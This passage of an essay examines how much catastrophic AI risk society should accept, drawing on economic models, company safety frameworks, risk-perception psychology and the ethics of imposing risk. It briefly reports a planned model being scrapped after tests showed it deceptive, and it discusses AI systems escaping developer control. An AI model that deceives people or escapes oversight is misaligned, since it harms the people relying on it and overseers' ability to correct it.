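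AI is equally dangerous and equally productive in all three rows. Two people who agree about everything AI will do could therefore disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction or only a one in fifty chance, because they disagree about how much people benefit from becoming very rich. Even when gamma is 3, Jones's society accepts a risk of 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit, though not for long.

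The model's result still depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the chance of extinction were 2% a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so society should never start, whatever gamma is. Someone who thinks gamma is 1 would therefore accept a one in three chance of extinction over 40 years at 1% a year, but refuse even one year at 2%.

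Gamma matters even more if a single gamble on AI could bring unlimited consumption immediately. When gamma is 1, the value of consumption has no ceiling, so society should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty. When gamma is 2, that value has a ceiling, and by the same arithmetic even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most one in seven. A sensible government probably wouldn't stake everyone's life on the first answer, and most people who heard it would probably conclude that the assumption behind it was wrong.

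Gamma is partly a fact about people, which researchers can estimate from how much they save or what they pay for insurance, so some of the disagreement over it is about evidence. But these are modest choices people make about their own money. Using them to decide how much risk of death to impose on everyone is a value judgment, and so is extending them to people 55 times as rich as anyone observed. Like a cost-benefit total, the simple model also does not account for who gains, and it does not require anyone to agree to the gamble.

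Jones also considers that AI could lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The acceptable risk is then much higher, even when gamma is 2 or 3, because people are accepting a risk of death in return for a longer life instead of more goods. So anyone using the model has to decide how much weight to give possible medical progress.

### The trade-offs behind any limit

Russell and Jones give very different answers partly because they make different choices on the three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues list. On the trade-off between harms and benefits, Russell gives benefits no weight, while Jones weighs them directly against the risk of extinction. International standards differ on this point too. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare a general risk management standard, which counts opportunities as well as harms, with a safety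 standard that counts only harms. They give priority to the safety standard because human life is at stake, which seems sensible but is still a value judgment.

Another trade-off is how much the cost of safety measures should count. Suppose a company could halve the risk from a model by delaying it for a year. Under a cap on risk, a company already below the cap need not wait, and a company above it must do whatever is necessary to get below it. Under a rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, the company might have to wait in both cases, if a year's delay is reasonable. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares his preferred rule to a barrier across a track. A system may pass only once its developer has shown that it has the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines. This puts the burden of proof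 on the developer, who cannot use costs as an excuse. Jones's simple society can only carry on or stop, so it cannot spend money on making AI safer.

Regulators also have to decide how to deal with uncertainty about the risk. If half of the experts put it at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, a regulator could act on the average, about 5%, or on the higher figure to be safe. It could also decide that experts who disagree by a factor of a hundred don't know enough to justify acting on any figure. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Averaging the estimates hides that uncertainty, but always acting on the highest one lets the most worried expert overrule the rest.

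Because estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. In an invented example, a regulator decides that an AI system may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than one in 10,000. Analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that a system that can give real laboratory help would raise each group's chance of success by one in 1,000. Together, those increases would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by about 2 percentage points, 200 times the limit. The ability to give real laboratory help therefore becomes the capability threshold, and a company whose system has it must have safeguards that stop at least 199 of every 200 attempts to get that help.

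Company staff can then test for laboratory help without estimating the chance of an attack each time. But everything in the example depends on the initial choice of one in 10,000, and a tester who saw only the capability threshold would not know that anyone had chosen that number. Koessler and colleagues think that fixing a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. They concede that it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

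Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues described risk management as a sequence that starts with planning, when an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and ends with mitigation, which continues until the risk meets those criteria. A more lenient criterion therefore means that the work stops sooner, however well people do the steps in between. Ziosi and colleagues sort the unresolved problems into those caused by a lack of scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. A dispute between Russell and Jones's society over a 1% yearly risk doesn't fit well into any of these groups, because the two sides could agree on the science, follow established practice and carry out their plans faithfully, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

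Other industries have sometimes consulted the public at this stage. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 work on its safety goals as an example. They also note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A regulator could have reached that rule without consulting the public, but laypeople can readily understand and dispute this kind of judgment about vulnerable people.

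### What the companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on model capabilities, risk estimates or other criteria, so a company could keep the promise without stating what probability of disaster it would accept. Twelve companies later published frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

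*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores depend on the researchers' judgment. They also measure written commitments, which are most of the evidence available to outsiders, so a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

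Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is another name for a risk threshold. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Two executives could both follow a rule to proceed only if the risk is "low" while one takes "low" to mean one in a hundred and the other one in a million. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold, said that where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This left the company to decide both how large the risks were and how much they mattered.

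The companies write these limits themselves, and it is often unclear who within a company applies them. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Californian law now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law can therefore hold a company to its own limit, but a company with a vague limit faces less risk of a fine.

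Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. There is a reasonable case for this, since a second system that helps people write dangerous computer code may add little danger if a rival already sells one. But each company can say this about the others. Five companies might each add a little to what the other four have made available, and the total could reach a level that none of them would have accepted at the start. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Russell believes the heads of the main companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, their decision to keep building does not show that they think a 25% chance of disaster is acceptable. They may only think the chance would be no lower if they stopped.

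When a company states no risk tolerance, its release decisions are the best evidence of one. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Tests can measure how often a model deceives people, but someone at OpenAI had to judge how much was too much, weighing the harm the model might do against the benefits to its users and the company's interests.

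The decision shows that this model was over OpenAI's limit, but not whether a model that deceived people half as often would have been. It also doesn't show how much the company cared about catastrophe, as opposed to lawsuits or its reputation. Russell responded, "I think it's about time". He has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, as he told NDTV in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. A government that did so would have to make the same judgment about deceptive models that OpenAI made, but before it knew whose product was at stake, and it could ask the public first.

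## What laypeople weigh when they judge a risk

A government that asked the public how much AI risk is acceptable would need some reason to trust the answers. One reason is the third premise, that lay judgments of risk depend on features that matter morally, such as whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them. Engineers and psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1960s. They have good evidence that people care about more than the number of deaths, but weaker evidence about exactly what else people care about.

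### Starr's accident statistics

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr treated accident statistics as evidence of the public's revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from what people have done or tolerated. He compared the risk of death from each activity with its estimated benefit per person, and he separated voluntary activities such as skiing from involuntary exposures such as electric power. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the risk people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

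A ratio of 1,000 would be strong support for the third premise, because it would mean that a whole society treats imposed risks as far worse than chosen ones. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) checked whether the same figures supported that ratio. The line for involuntary risks was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he could have put that point anywhere along the benefit axis. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted the curves by computer, involuntary risk rose with benefit to the power of 6, and voluntary risk with benefit to the power of 1.8.

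The two lines now crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit. If voluntary risks were 1,000 times greater at one level of benefit, they would be about 54 times greater at double that level and no greater at about five times that level. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative. They added that there were too few data points to justify any fitted curve, including their own.

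Starr's estimates of benefit were as unreliable as his curves. He valued electric power at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the electricity, gas and sanitary industries together produced only about $100 per person. Neither figure is simply wrong, but under the cube rule, dividing the benefit by ten divides the acceptable risk by 1,000. The choice of figure therefore changes the acceptable risk by as much as the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

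A deeper problem is that even perfect statistics would record what happened to people, not what they believed. Someone who took up smoking in 1940 without knowing that it causes cancer did not reveal a willingness to risk cancer. People also take risks for prestige, and they drive more both when roads get safer and when they get richer. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it. That seems right, and the direction of Starr's finding may well be right too. Starr attached caveats to his numbers, but other people quoted the numbers as if they were laws of behaviour.

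### Asking people instead

In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues replied to Starr with *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, a study of expressed preferences, which are those people state when asked. The 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, and included members' husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

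The respondents judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefits to society and others only the risk of dying. Those judging risk ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. The instructions called this "a difficult, if not impossible, task" and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or highway safety.

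All the respondents then judged whether each item was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth the cost. The researchers divided the risk score by this factor to get an acceptable level of risk. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and respondents thought they should be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

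In 1978 respondents called the risk too high in half of their judgments and acceptable in 40%. This directly challenges Starr's method, which assumes that society has already reached an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. But Starr was right that people allow more risk for more benefit. The correlation between the level of risk people found acceptable and the benefit was 0.42 among those who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. Even in the first group, benefits accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the risk people would allow.

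Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people in 2013 ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as in 1978. But respondents now called the risk acceptable in two-thirds of their judgments, and the relationship between acceptable risk and benefit had disappeared. Some of the 2013 figures are hard to believe. People apparently wanted skiing and police work to be about 12 times safer, but thought the risks of smoking and handguns, which they rated among the most dangerous items, were about right. Respect for free choice can't explain this, since the same people rated skiing as slightly more voluntary than smoking. Carelessness is also an unlikely cause, since both halves of the sample gave similar answers. The figures may have been matched to the wrong activities, which would produce this kind of pattern and could also have removed the correlation, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the 2013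 figures for acceptable risk deserve little weight.

### Dread and unknown risk

In the last part of both studies, respondents rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged how voluntary the risk is, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how much a careful person can control it. They also judged whether it is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. The psychometric paradigm is the method of having people rate many hazards on many qualities and looking for the patterns behind their ratings.

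The researchers began by averaging the ratings, so that each hazard had nine numbers. These are some of the averages from 2013.

| Quality (7 is the most) | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Food colouring | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
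| Harm is delayed | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Some of the ratings rose and fell together across the 30 hazards. The dread rating had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating for fatality and 0.68 with the rating for killing many people at once. The ratings for ignorance among the people exposed and ignorance among scientists had a correlation of 0.85, but dread had little correlation with either. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying scores from which all the ratings can be roughly rebuilt, much as a single score for mathematics might replace separate marks in algebra and geometry. Here, two scores accounted for most of the variation in the ratings.

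Two factors describe how laypeople see a hazard. Dread risk is high when a hazard seems terrible, uncontrollable and likely to kill many people. Unknown risk is high when a hazard seems new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Aviation is high on dread risk and low on unknown risk, food colouring is the reverse, and bicycles are low on both. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread risk mattered most to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they judged the hazard and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk.

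This looks like good evidence for the third premise, since killing many people at once plausibly matters morally. But dread risk combines several characteristics, and a strong response to the combination might reflect concern for the victims or mostly fear. The original nine scales also left out fairness, so the 1978 study could not show whether people cared about it. Later researchers asked whether the people who bear a risk are the ones who benefit from it, and found that people tended to dread a risk more when they were not.

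It is even harder to tell what role voluntariness plays. In 1978 it was grouped with unknown risk, but in 2013 it contributed more to dread risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents tended to see involuntary risks as uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.80) and as new (0.71). So if people are stricter about nuclear power than about bicycles, we can't tell from the ratings whether they object to having nuclear power imposed on them or to being unable to control it.

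Slovic and colleagues suggested separating such features by inventing hazards that combine them independently. A researcher might describe two chemical plants that will each kill one neighbour a year, and say that the neighbours of one voted to have it while the neighbours of the other had no vote. If people demanded more safety at the second plant, dread and novelty could not explain the difference. This would test the third premise better than ratings of real hazards, where the features are mixed together.

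### Experts, laypeople and the death toll

When experts rate how risky something is, their ratings follow technical estimates of how many people it kills each year. Laypeople's ratings follow those estimates less closely. Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople who are asked to estimate yearly deaths give figures somewhat like the technical ones, but that their risk ratings differ from their own estimates. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than cars may know that cars kill more people, but she is also considering other things, such as the threat of a catastrophe or of harm to future generations.

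Lay estimates of risk contain serious errors. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples from that work. People thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, but strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers had a similar bias, printing about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Respondents were also overconfident. Nearly a third gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumbered suicides, which was false.

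In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic argued that laypeople sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. Laypeople's risk ratings differ from their own estimates of deaths, which supports him because it shows that mistaken estimates don't fully explain the ratings. The argument for lay competence relies on a similar division of labor, in which experts correct the estimates of deaths and laypeople decide what else should count.

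Some apparent overreactions also have a sensible basis. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and hurt the nuclear industry worldwide. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. They had 21 women rate ten invented accidents that differed in how many people died and how much people could learn from them about the danger. The number of deaths determined how much suffering the women thought an accident caused, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they thought should go into preventing another. Those answers depended on what people could learn from the accident. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model suggests that other cars of that model could crash too.

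In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how much of a warning an accident that killed one or two people would be. The ratings were highest for hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. A careful engineer would also treat a small accident as a warning if nobody understood the technology well. So part of what looks like laypeople's sensitivity to values may be a reasonable response to poor evidence, which belongs in the risk estimate.

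Other researchers doubt the contrast between experts and laypeople. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing the two groups in 2001 and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that the best-known comparison relied on about 15 experts from assorted fields, who could not all have been expert on every hazard they rated. These criticisms weaken the idea that laypeople notice something experts miss, but they do much less to weaken the third premise, which requires only that laypeople respond to morally relevant features, whether or not experts do too.

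### What the averages hide

The strongest results come from averages over many people, which can mislead about individuals. Suppose everyone finds nuclear power both more dreadful and riskier than cycling. Dread and perceived risk will then correlate perfectly across the two hazards, but the people who dread nuclear power most may not be the ones who rate it riskiest. The averages would explain why nuclear power worries people more than cycling does, but not why some people fear it and others don't.

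Slovic and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing the ratings of 95 laypeople, comparing individuals' views of each hazard separately. People usually rated a hazard as somewhat riskier if they thought its consequences were more severe, and for 13 of the 30 hazards they also did so if they dreaded it more. Voluntariness, control, newness, delay and the two kinds of ignorance had almost no relationship with how risky a person thought a hazard was. The one modest exception was pesticides, which people rated as riskier if they saw the exposure as involuntary. Whether a hazard can kill many people at once was related to perceived risk mainly for four hazards, including nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues called these results "modest support" for their theory, which is fair.

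They offered two reasonable explanations for the weak results. A mistake affects one person's ratings more than it affects an average, and if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, differences in dread can't explain differences in people's other judgments. A team led by Gardner had sought out people who would disagree about nuclear power, including members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group), carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among those 367 people, many of the patterns found in the averages also appeared in the differences between individuals.

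Another excuse applies to voluntariness in particular, because the researchers had asked respondents for the risk of dying, and a risk is no more deadly for being involuntary. Someone who answered exactly that question should have ignored voluntariness, but could still have demanded more protection from imposed risks. The third premise is about what risk people think acceptable, so the more relevant result is the 1978 finding that dread and unknown risk helped to predict how much risk people would allow for a given benefit. That finding also came from averages, in a small sample of mostly like-minded people.

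The patterns also depend on the method. When Johnson and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people how similar hazards were, without giving them any scales, homicide ended up beside war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual qualities were very different. Slovic and colleagues accepted that no universal map of risk perception exists. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that the whole approach ignores the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Otway, who had refitted Starr's curves, and a colleague later argued that the real dispute is over whether institutions are legitimate and share out hazards and benefits fairly. If they were right, someone who rates a reactor as risky may be objecting, possibly on moral grounds, to the people who run it.

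### Rating AI on the same scales

The psychometric paradigm doesn't fit catastrophic AI risk well. People who fear AI describe it as new, poorly understood, imposed on everyone and impossible to control once it goes wrong. If the public agreed, AI would rank near nuclear power, high on both dread and unknown risk, and laypeople would probably want strict regulation. But the scales are too short to separate extinction from much smaller disasters. In 2013 respondents gave commercial aviation 6.00 for its capacity to kill many people at once and nuclear power 5.97, so a plane crash scores close to the top, and extinction could score at most one point higher. The ratings therefore can't show whether laypeople sensibly weigh the difference between losing one aircraft and losing everyone.

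"AI" is also a vaguer item than "bicycles". One respondent might be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and another of a system that escapes human control, and the average of their ratings would describe neither view. Slovic and colleagues report that splitting nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents made little difference to the patterns, but most people already have a rough idea of what a nuclear accident is. Researchers would do better to describe particular AI disasters, and to vary who chose the risk and who benefits from it. They should also compare individuals, because the political argument over AI is mostly between people who disagree about a single hazard.

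### Whether people should weigh what they do

The third premise claims both that laypeople respond to certain features of a risk and that those features matter ethically. Better studies of laypeople's ratings would still support only the first claim. Suppose a careful survey found that people demand twice as much protection from a hazard when its victims live in a wealthy suburb. Even if the finding were reliable, no decent regulator would write it into a safety standard.

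The same gap appears when researchers try to put lay concerns into a formula. Fischhoff and two colleagues measured the risk of energy technologies as a weighted sum of deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk. In an invented case, coal causes ten deaths and has a dread score of 1, while nuclear power causes two deaths and has a dread score of 9. If each death counts as 1 and dread counts for nothing, coal is five times as risky. If each point of dread also counts as 1, the two are equal at 11, and if it counts as 2, nuclear power is clearly riskier. Surveys can measure the weight people give to dread, but someone still has to argue for using that weight. Fischhoff and colleagues did not claim to have found the correct definition of risk.

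Some of the features that influence laypeople's judgments of risk look less relevant when we ask why they should matter. People are calmer about risks they feel they can control, such as driving. But *Facts vs. Fears* points out that most drivers believe they are better than average, so some of that calm rests on a mistake. Newness is a good reason for caution when it means that nobody has much evidence, but a poor one when it means only that a thing is unfamiliar. The consent of the people at risk seems most likely to hold up as a reason, and the case for it depends on what people owe one another, not on what survey respondents in Oregon thought.

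## Consent, voluntariness and fairness when the risk is imposed on everyone

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about when it is wrong to put other people at risk. Nearly all agree that a person may drive carefully past a stranger who never agreed to the danger, but may not pull the trigger of a revolver aimed at her, even if only one chamber is loaded. They disagree about why. If the reason has to do with consent or fairness, then laypeople who are stricter about imposed risks are responding to something morally relevant.

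### Agreeing to a risk

A risk is voluntary when a person takes it on knowing roughly what it involves and having a reasonable alternative, as a climber does. It is imposed when other people create it for someone who has not chosen it. Many risks fall in between, like those a worker takes by moving next to an industrial plant because the rent is low.

Actual consent is agreement that a person gives, for example by signing a form. Hypothetical consent is agreement that she would give if she were asked, well informed and reasonable. Surgeons rely on it when they operate on unconscious patients. Hypothetical consent is weaker than actual consent because other people have to guess at it, and it often does not excuse a failure to ask. Someone who would gladly have lent her car can still complain if a neighbour takes it without asking.

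A risk is fairly distributed when the people who bear it get a reasonable share of the benefits and nobody bears it just because they are poor or powerless. Consent does not guarantee fairness. If a poor town votes to accept a waste dump because it needs the money, the arrangement may still be unfair.

Three invented cases help compare the theories. A driver on her way to buy milk has a one in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian she passes. A dam that supplies a city of 500,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance each year of failing and drowning all 200 people in the village below. A laboratory is developing a drug that would save 20,000 lives, but the work carries a one in a million chance of an accident that would kill all eight billion people on Earth.

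### Adding up harms and benefits

The simplest view, which underlies cost-benefit analysis, is that a risk is permissible if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. On this view, the driver may make her trip to buy milk. The city should build the dam if it would otherwise burn coal whose smoke kills three of its residents a year, because the dam's expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. The laboratory may also go ahead, because a one in a million chance of eight billion deaths is 8,000 expected deaths, and the drug would save more people than that.

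In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) does the same calculation for an AI model with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. He calls the result, 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

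There is a serious argument for choosing the option with the fewest total deaths. The people killed by coal smoke never agreed to it either, and a city that gives up the dam out of respect for 200 villagers lets far more people die. But a death total doesn't reflect whether the villagers share the dam's electricity, or whether they voted for the dam or first heard of it when the bulldozers arrived.

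Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes an even harder case for this view, in which a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out, so there is no injury or fear to count, and the man's enjoyment might even make the total positive. Yet no amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed a right.

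### A right not to be put at risk

Perhaps, then, people have a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm. Without limits, this right would forbid nearly everything, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), recognised that if killing someone violates her rights, it is hard to say how small a chance of killing her would also violate them.

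Limiting the right to chances above some threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the right covers only chances above one in 500,000. The man with the revolver could then choose at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. His chance of killing his victim would be one in 600,000, below the threshold, but it would still be wrong for him to pull the trigger. Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson both discussed cases of this kind.

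A threshold also goes wrong when many people share a risk. Smith takes an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond or in a river. Dumping it in the pond would give his one neighbour there a one in 1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in the river would give each of the million people downstream a one in a million chance. The threshold protects the neighbour but nobody on the river, although dumping in the river has almost a two in three chance of harming at least one person. In the laboratory case, each person on Earth faces a one in a million chance, so under the threshold the laboratory infringes nobody's right even though it puts every life at risk.

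McCarthy keeps the unlimited right against having risk imposed on us, but allows good reasons to override it. For example, a man who will die without a drug may take it from someone else's stockpile if he has no time to ask. But people put their neighbours at a small risk by making toast, and they do it for very slight reasons. A right that such reasons can override gives little protection. McCarthy adds, following a suggestion of Thomson's, that playing roulette on a neighbour is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour only because someone has promised him toast for it. This man doesn't want to endanger his neighbour, but he is hardly better than a man who does. If Smith is right, an AI company's lack of intent to cause a catastrophe is not much of a defence.

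Rights theorists could instead allow people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both the threshold and compensation, and thinks paralysis probably defeats the right unless someone can justify a particular threshold. The laboratory would have to pay compensation in advance, since nobody would be left after a catastrophe to pay or receive it.

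Smith's own solution is that risk can be judged not only by probability but also by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much it would call for a special explanation. If a toaster kills a neighbour, investigators look for a fault, but a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up needs no such explanation, however many empty revolvers were on the table. A well-built dam is like the toaster, but the laboratory is like it only if its scientists understand what they are handling. An AI system escaping its developers' control would probably surprise fewer people than a death caused by a toaster, since some of the developers give it a one-in-ten chance, and that would put AI closer to the revolver. However, the test is hard to apply to a technology with no normal behaviour to compare against, and it seems to take little account of how many people would die.

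### Exchanging risks fairly

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), also starts from a right against exposure to risk, but he thinks other considerations can override it. Roughly, people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a social practice that benefits her and that is fair, or that people keep trying to make fair. She should also have as much influence over the risk as other people in her position can have.

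The pedestrian need not consent to the risk from this particular driver, because she too rides in cars and eats food that came by lorry. She and other road users endanger one another, and she is better off than she would be in a world without traffic. Someone who never travels by road and lives on a street with no pavement has a stronger complaint. The dam is permissible if the villagers get its electricity, a warning system and a real say in its design. It is impermissible if the city chose the valley because the people there were too poor to object. This reasoning explains why driving is permissible without setting a threshold for acceptable risk, and why laypeople dread a hazard more when the benefits go to someone else.

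The principle that people may impose risks on each other when everyone gains from the exchange is harder to apply to an AI laboratory. The result depends on which practice the laboratory belongs to. Nearly everyone has gained from two centuries of technical progress, so a company could claim that its dangerous project is simply the latest part of it. If the practice is building machines that might kill everyone, almost nobody has gained from it yet. Someone has to choose the description, much as someone has to choose whether to measure the risk of coal mining by deaths per ton or deaths per miner. People outside the laboratory also cannot impose a similar risk on the scientists in return. And accepting the risks of traffic can benefit people over a lifetime because the good and bad days average out, which they can't do after an accident that kills everyone at once.

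An AI policy could try to meet Hansson's conditions by giving everyone some share of the gains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose this in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, partly because everyone bears the risk. A guaranteed share would make the risk fairer, but people who never wanted to take it would still have had no say.

### Counting the chance or the victim

Under the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so mild inconveniences to a million people cannot together outweigh one person's death.

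Contractualists disagree about what someone at risk is entitled to object to. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view, on which she objects to her prospects before the event, so a small chance of death gives her a small complaint. On the ex post view, which Scanlon held, the complaint belongs to whoever dies and has the full weight of a death.

The ex ante and ex post views can lead to opposite conclusions about the dam. A villager faces a one in 10,000 chance of drowning each year. If the city burns coal instead, a resident faces about a one in 167,000 chance of dying from the smoke. The villager's complaint is almost 17 times as strong, so the ex ante view counts against the dam unless the city moves the villagers or makes the dam much safer. Yet the dam would kill far fewer people on average. Coal will certainly kill three people this year, while the dam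 will almost certainly kill nobody. If contractualists discount a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victim, the ex post view favours the dam.

Both views have awkward results. Some driver will kill somebody this year, and death is worse than anyone's inconvenience at having to walk, so the ex post view seems to forbid driving. Scanlon thought such activities were permissible if people took reasonable precautions. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that the ex post view is still viable and looks for the best reply to the problem.

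The ex ante view can change its answer when only people's knowledge changes. Suppose a blood test could show which three residents the coal smoke will kill. Before the test, each resident has a tiny complaint against burning coal. After it, three of them face certain death and burning coal becomes indefensible, so the city would have a reason not to run the test. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept.

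Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise, discounting complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. If the three victims will die because they already have weak lungs, they have a full complaint even though nobody can name them. With AI, whether a given system would turn on its makers may already be a fact about the system, in which case an estimate of 10% mostly measures what people don't know. On Steuwer's view, that ignorance would not weaken anyone's complaint. But the view would give little help to an official who has to decide today whether to allow the system.

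An accident that kills everyone is a problem for every kind of contractualist. Compare the laboratory with a popular food additive that gives each of eight billion people a separate one in a million chance of death. The additive will kill about 8,000 people, while the laboratory will probably kill nobody but might kill everybody. On the ex ante view the two are alike, because each person's chance of death is the same, and on the discounted ex post view the laboratory is much easier to justify. Yet most people would surely find the laboratory more alarming. A contractualist could say that each person's complaint is greater when everyone dies, because she also loses the children and the work that she hoped would outlast her. That seems true, but it is probably not all that is wrong with killing everyone.

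Every view here except adding up gives direct weight to whether the people at risk agreed, would agree, or share in the benefits. Laypeople who ask for more protection from imposed risks therefore have philosophical support. But none of these theories gives a factor close to the 1,000 that Starr thought he had found.

### Nobody can leave

A villager who dislikes the dam can move away, though with difficulty, so a city could argue that anyone who stays has accepted the risk. That argument is weak, since the child next to the chemical plant can't choose to leave, and it doesn't apply at all to the laboratory, because nobody can move away from the risk it creates. Boycotts don't help either, because someone who refuses to use AI products faces the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as someone who uses them all day.

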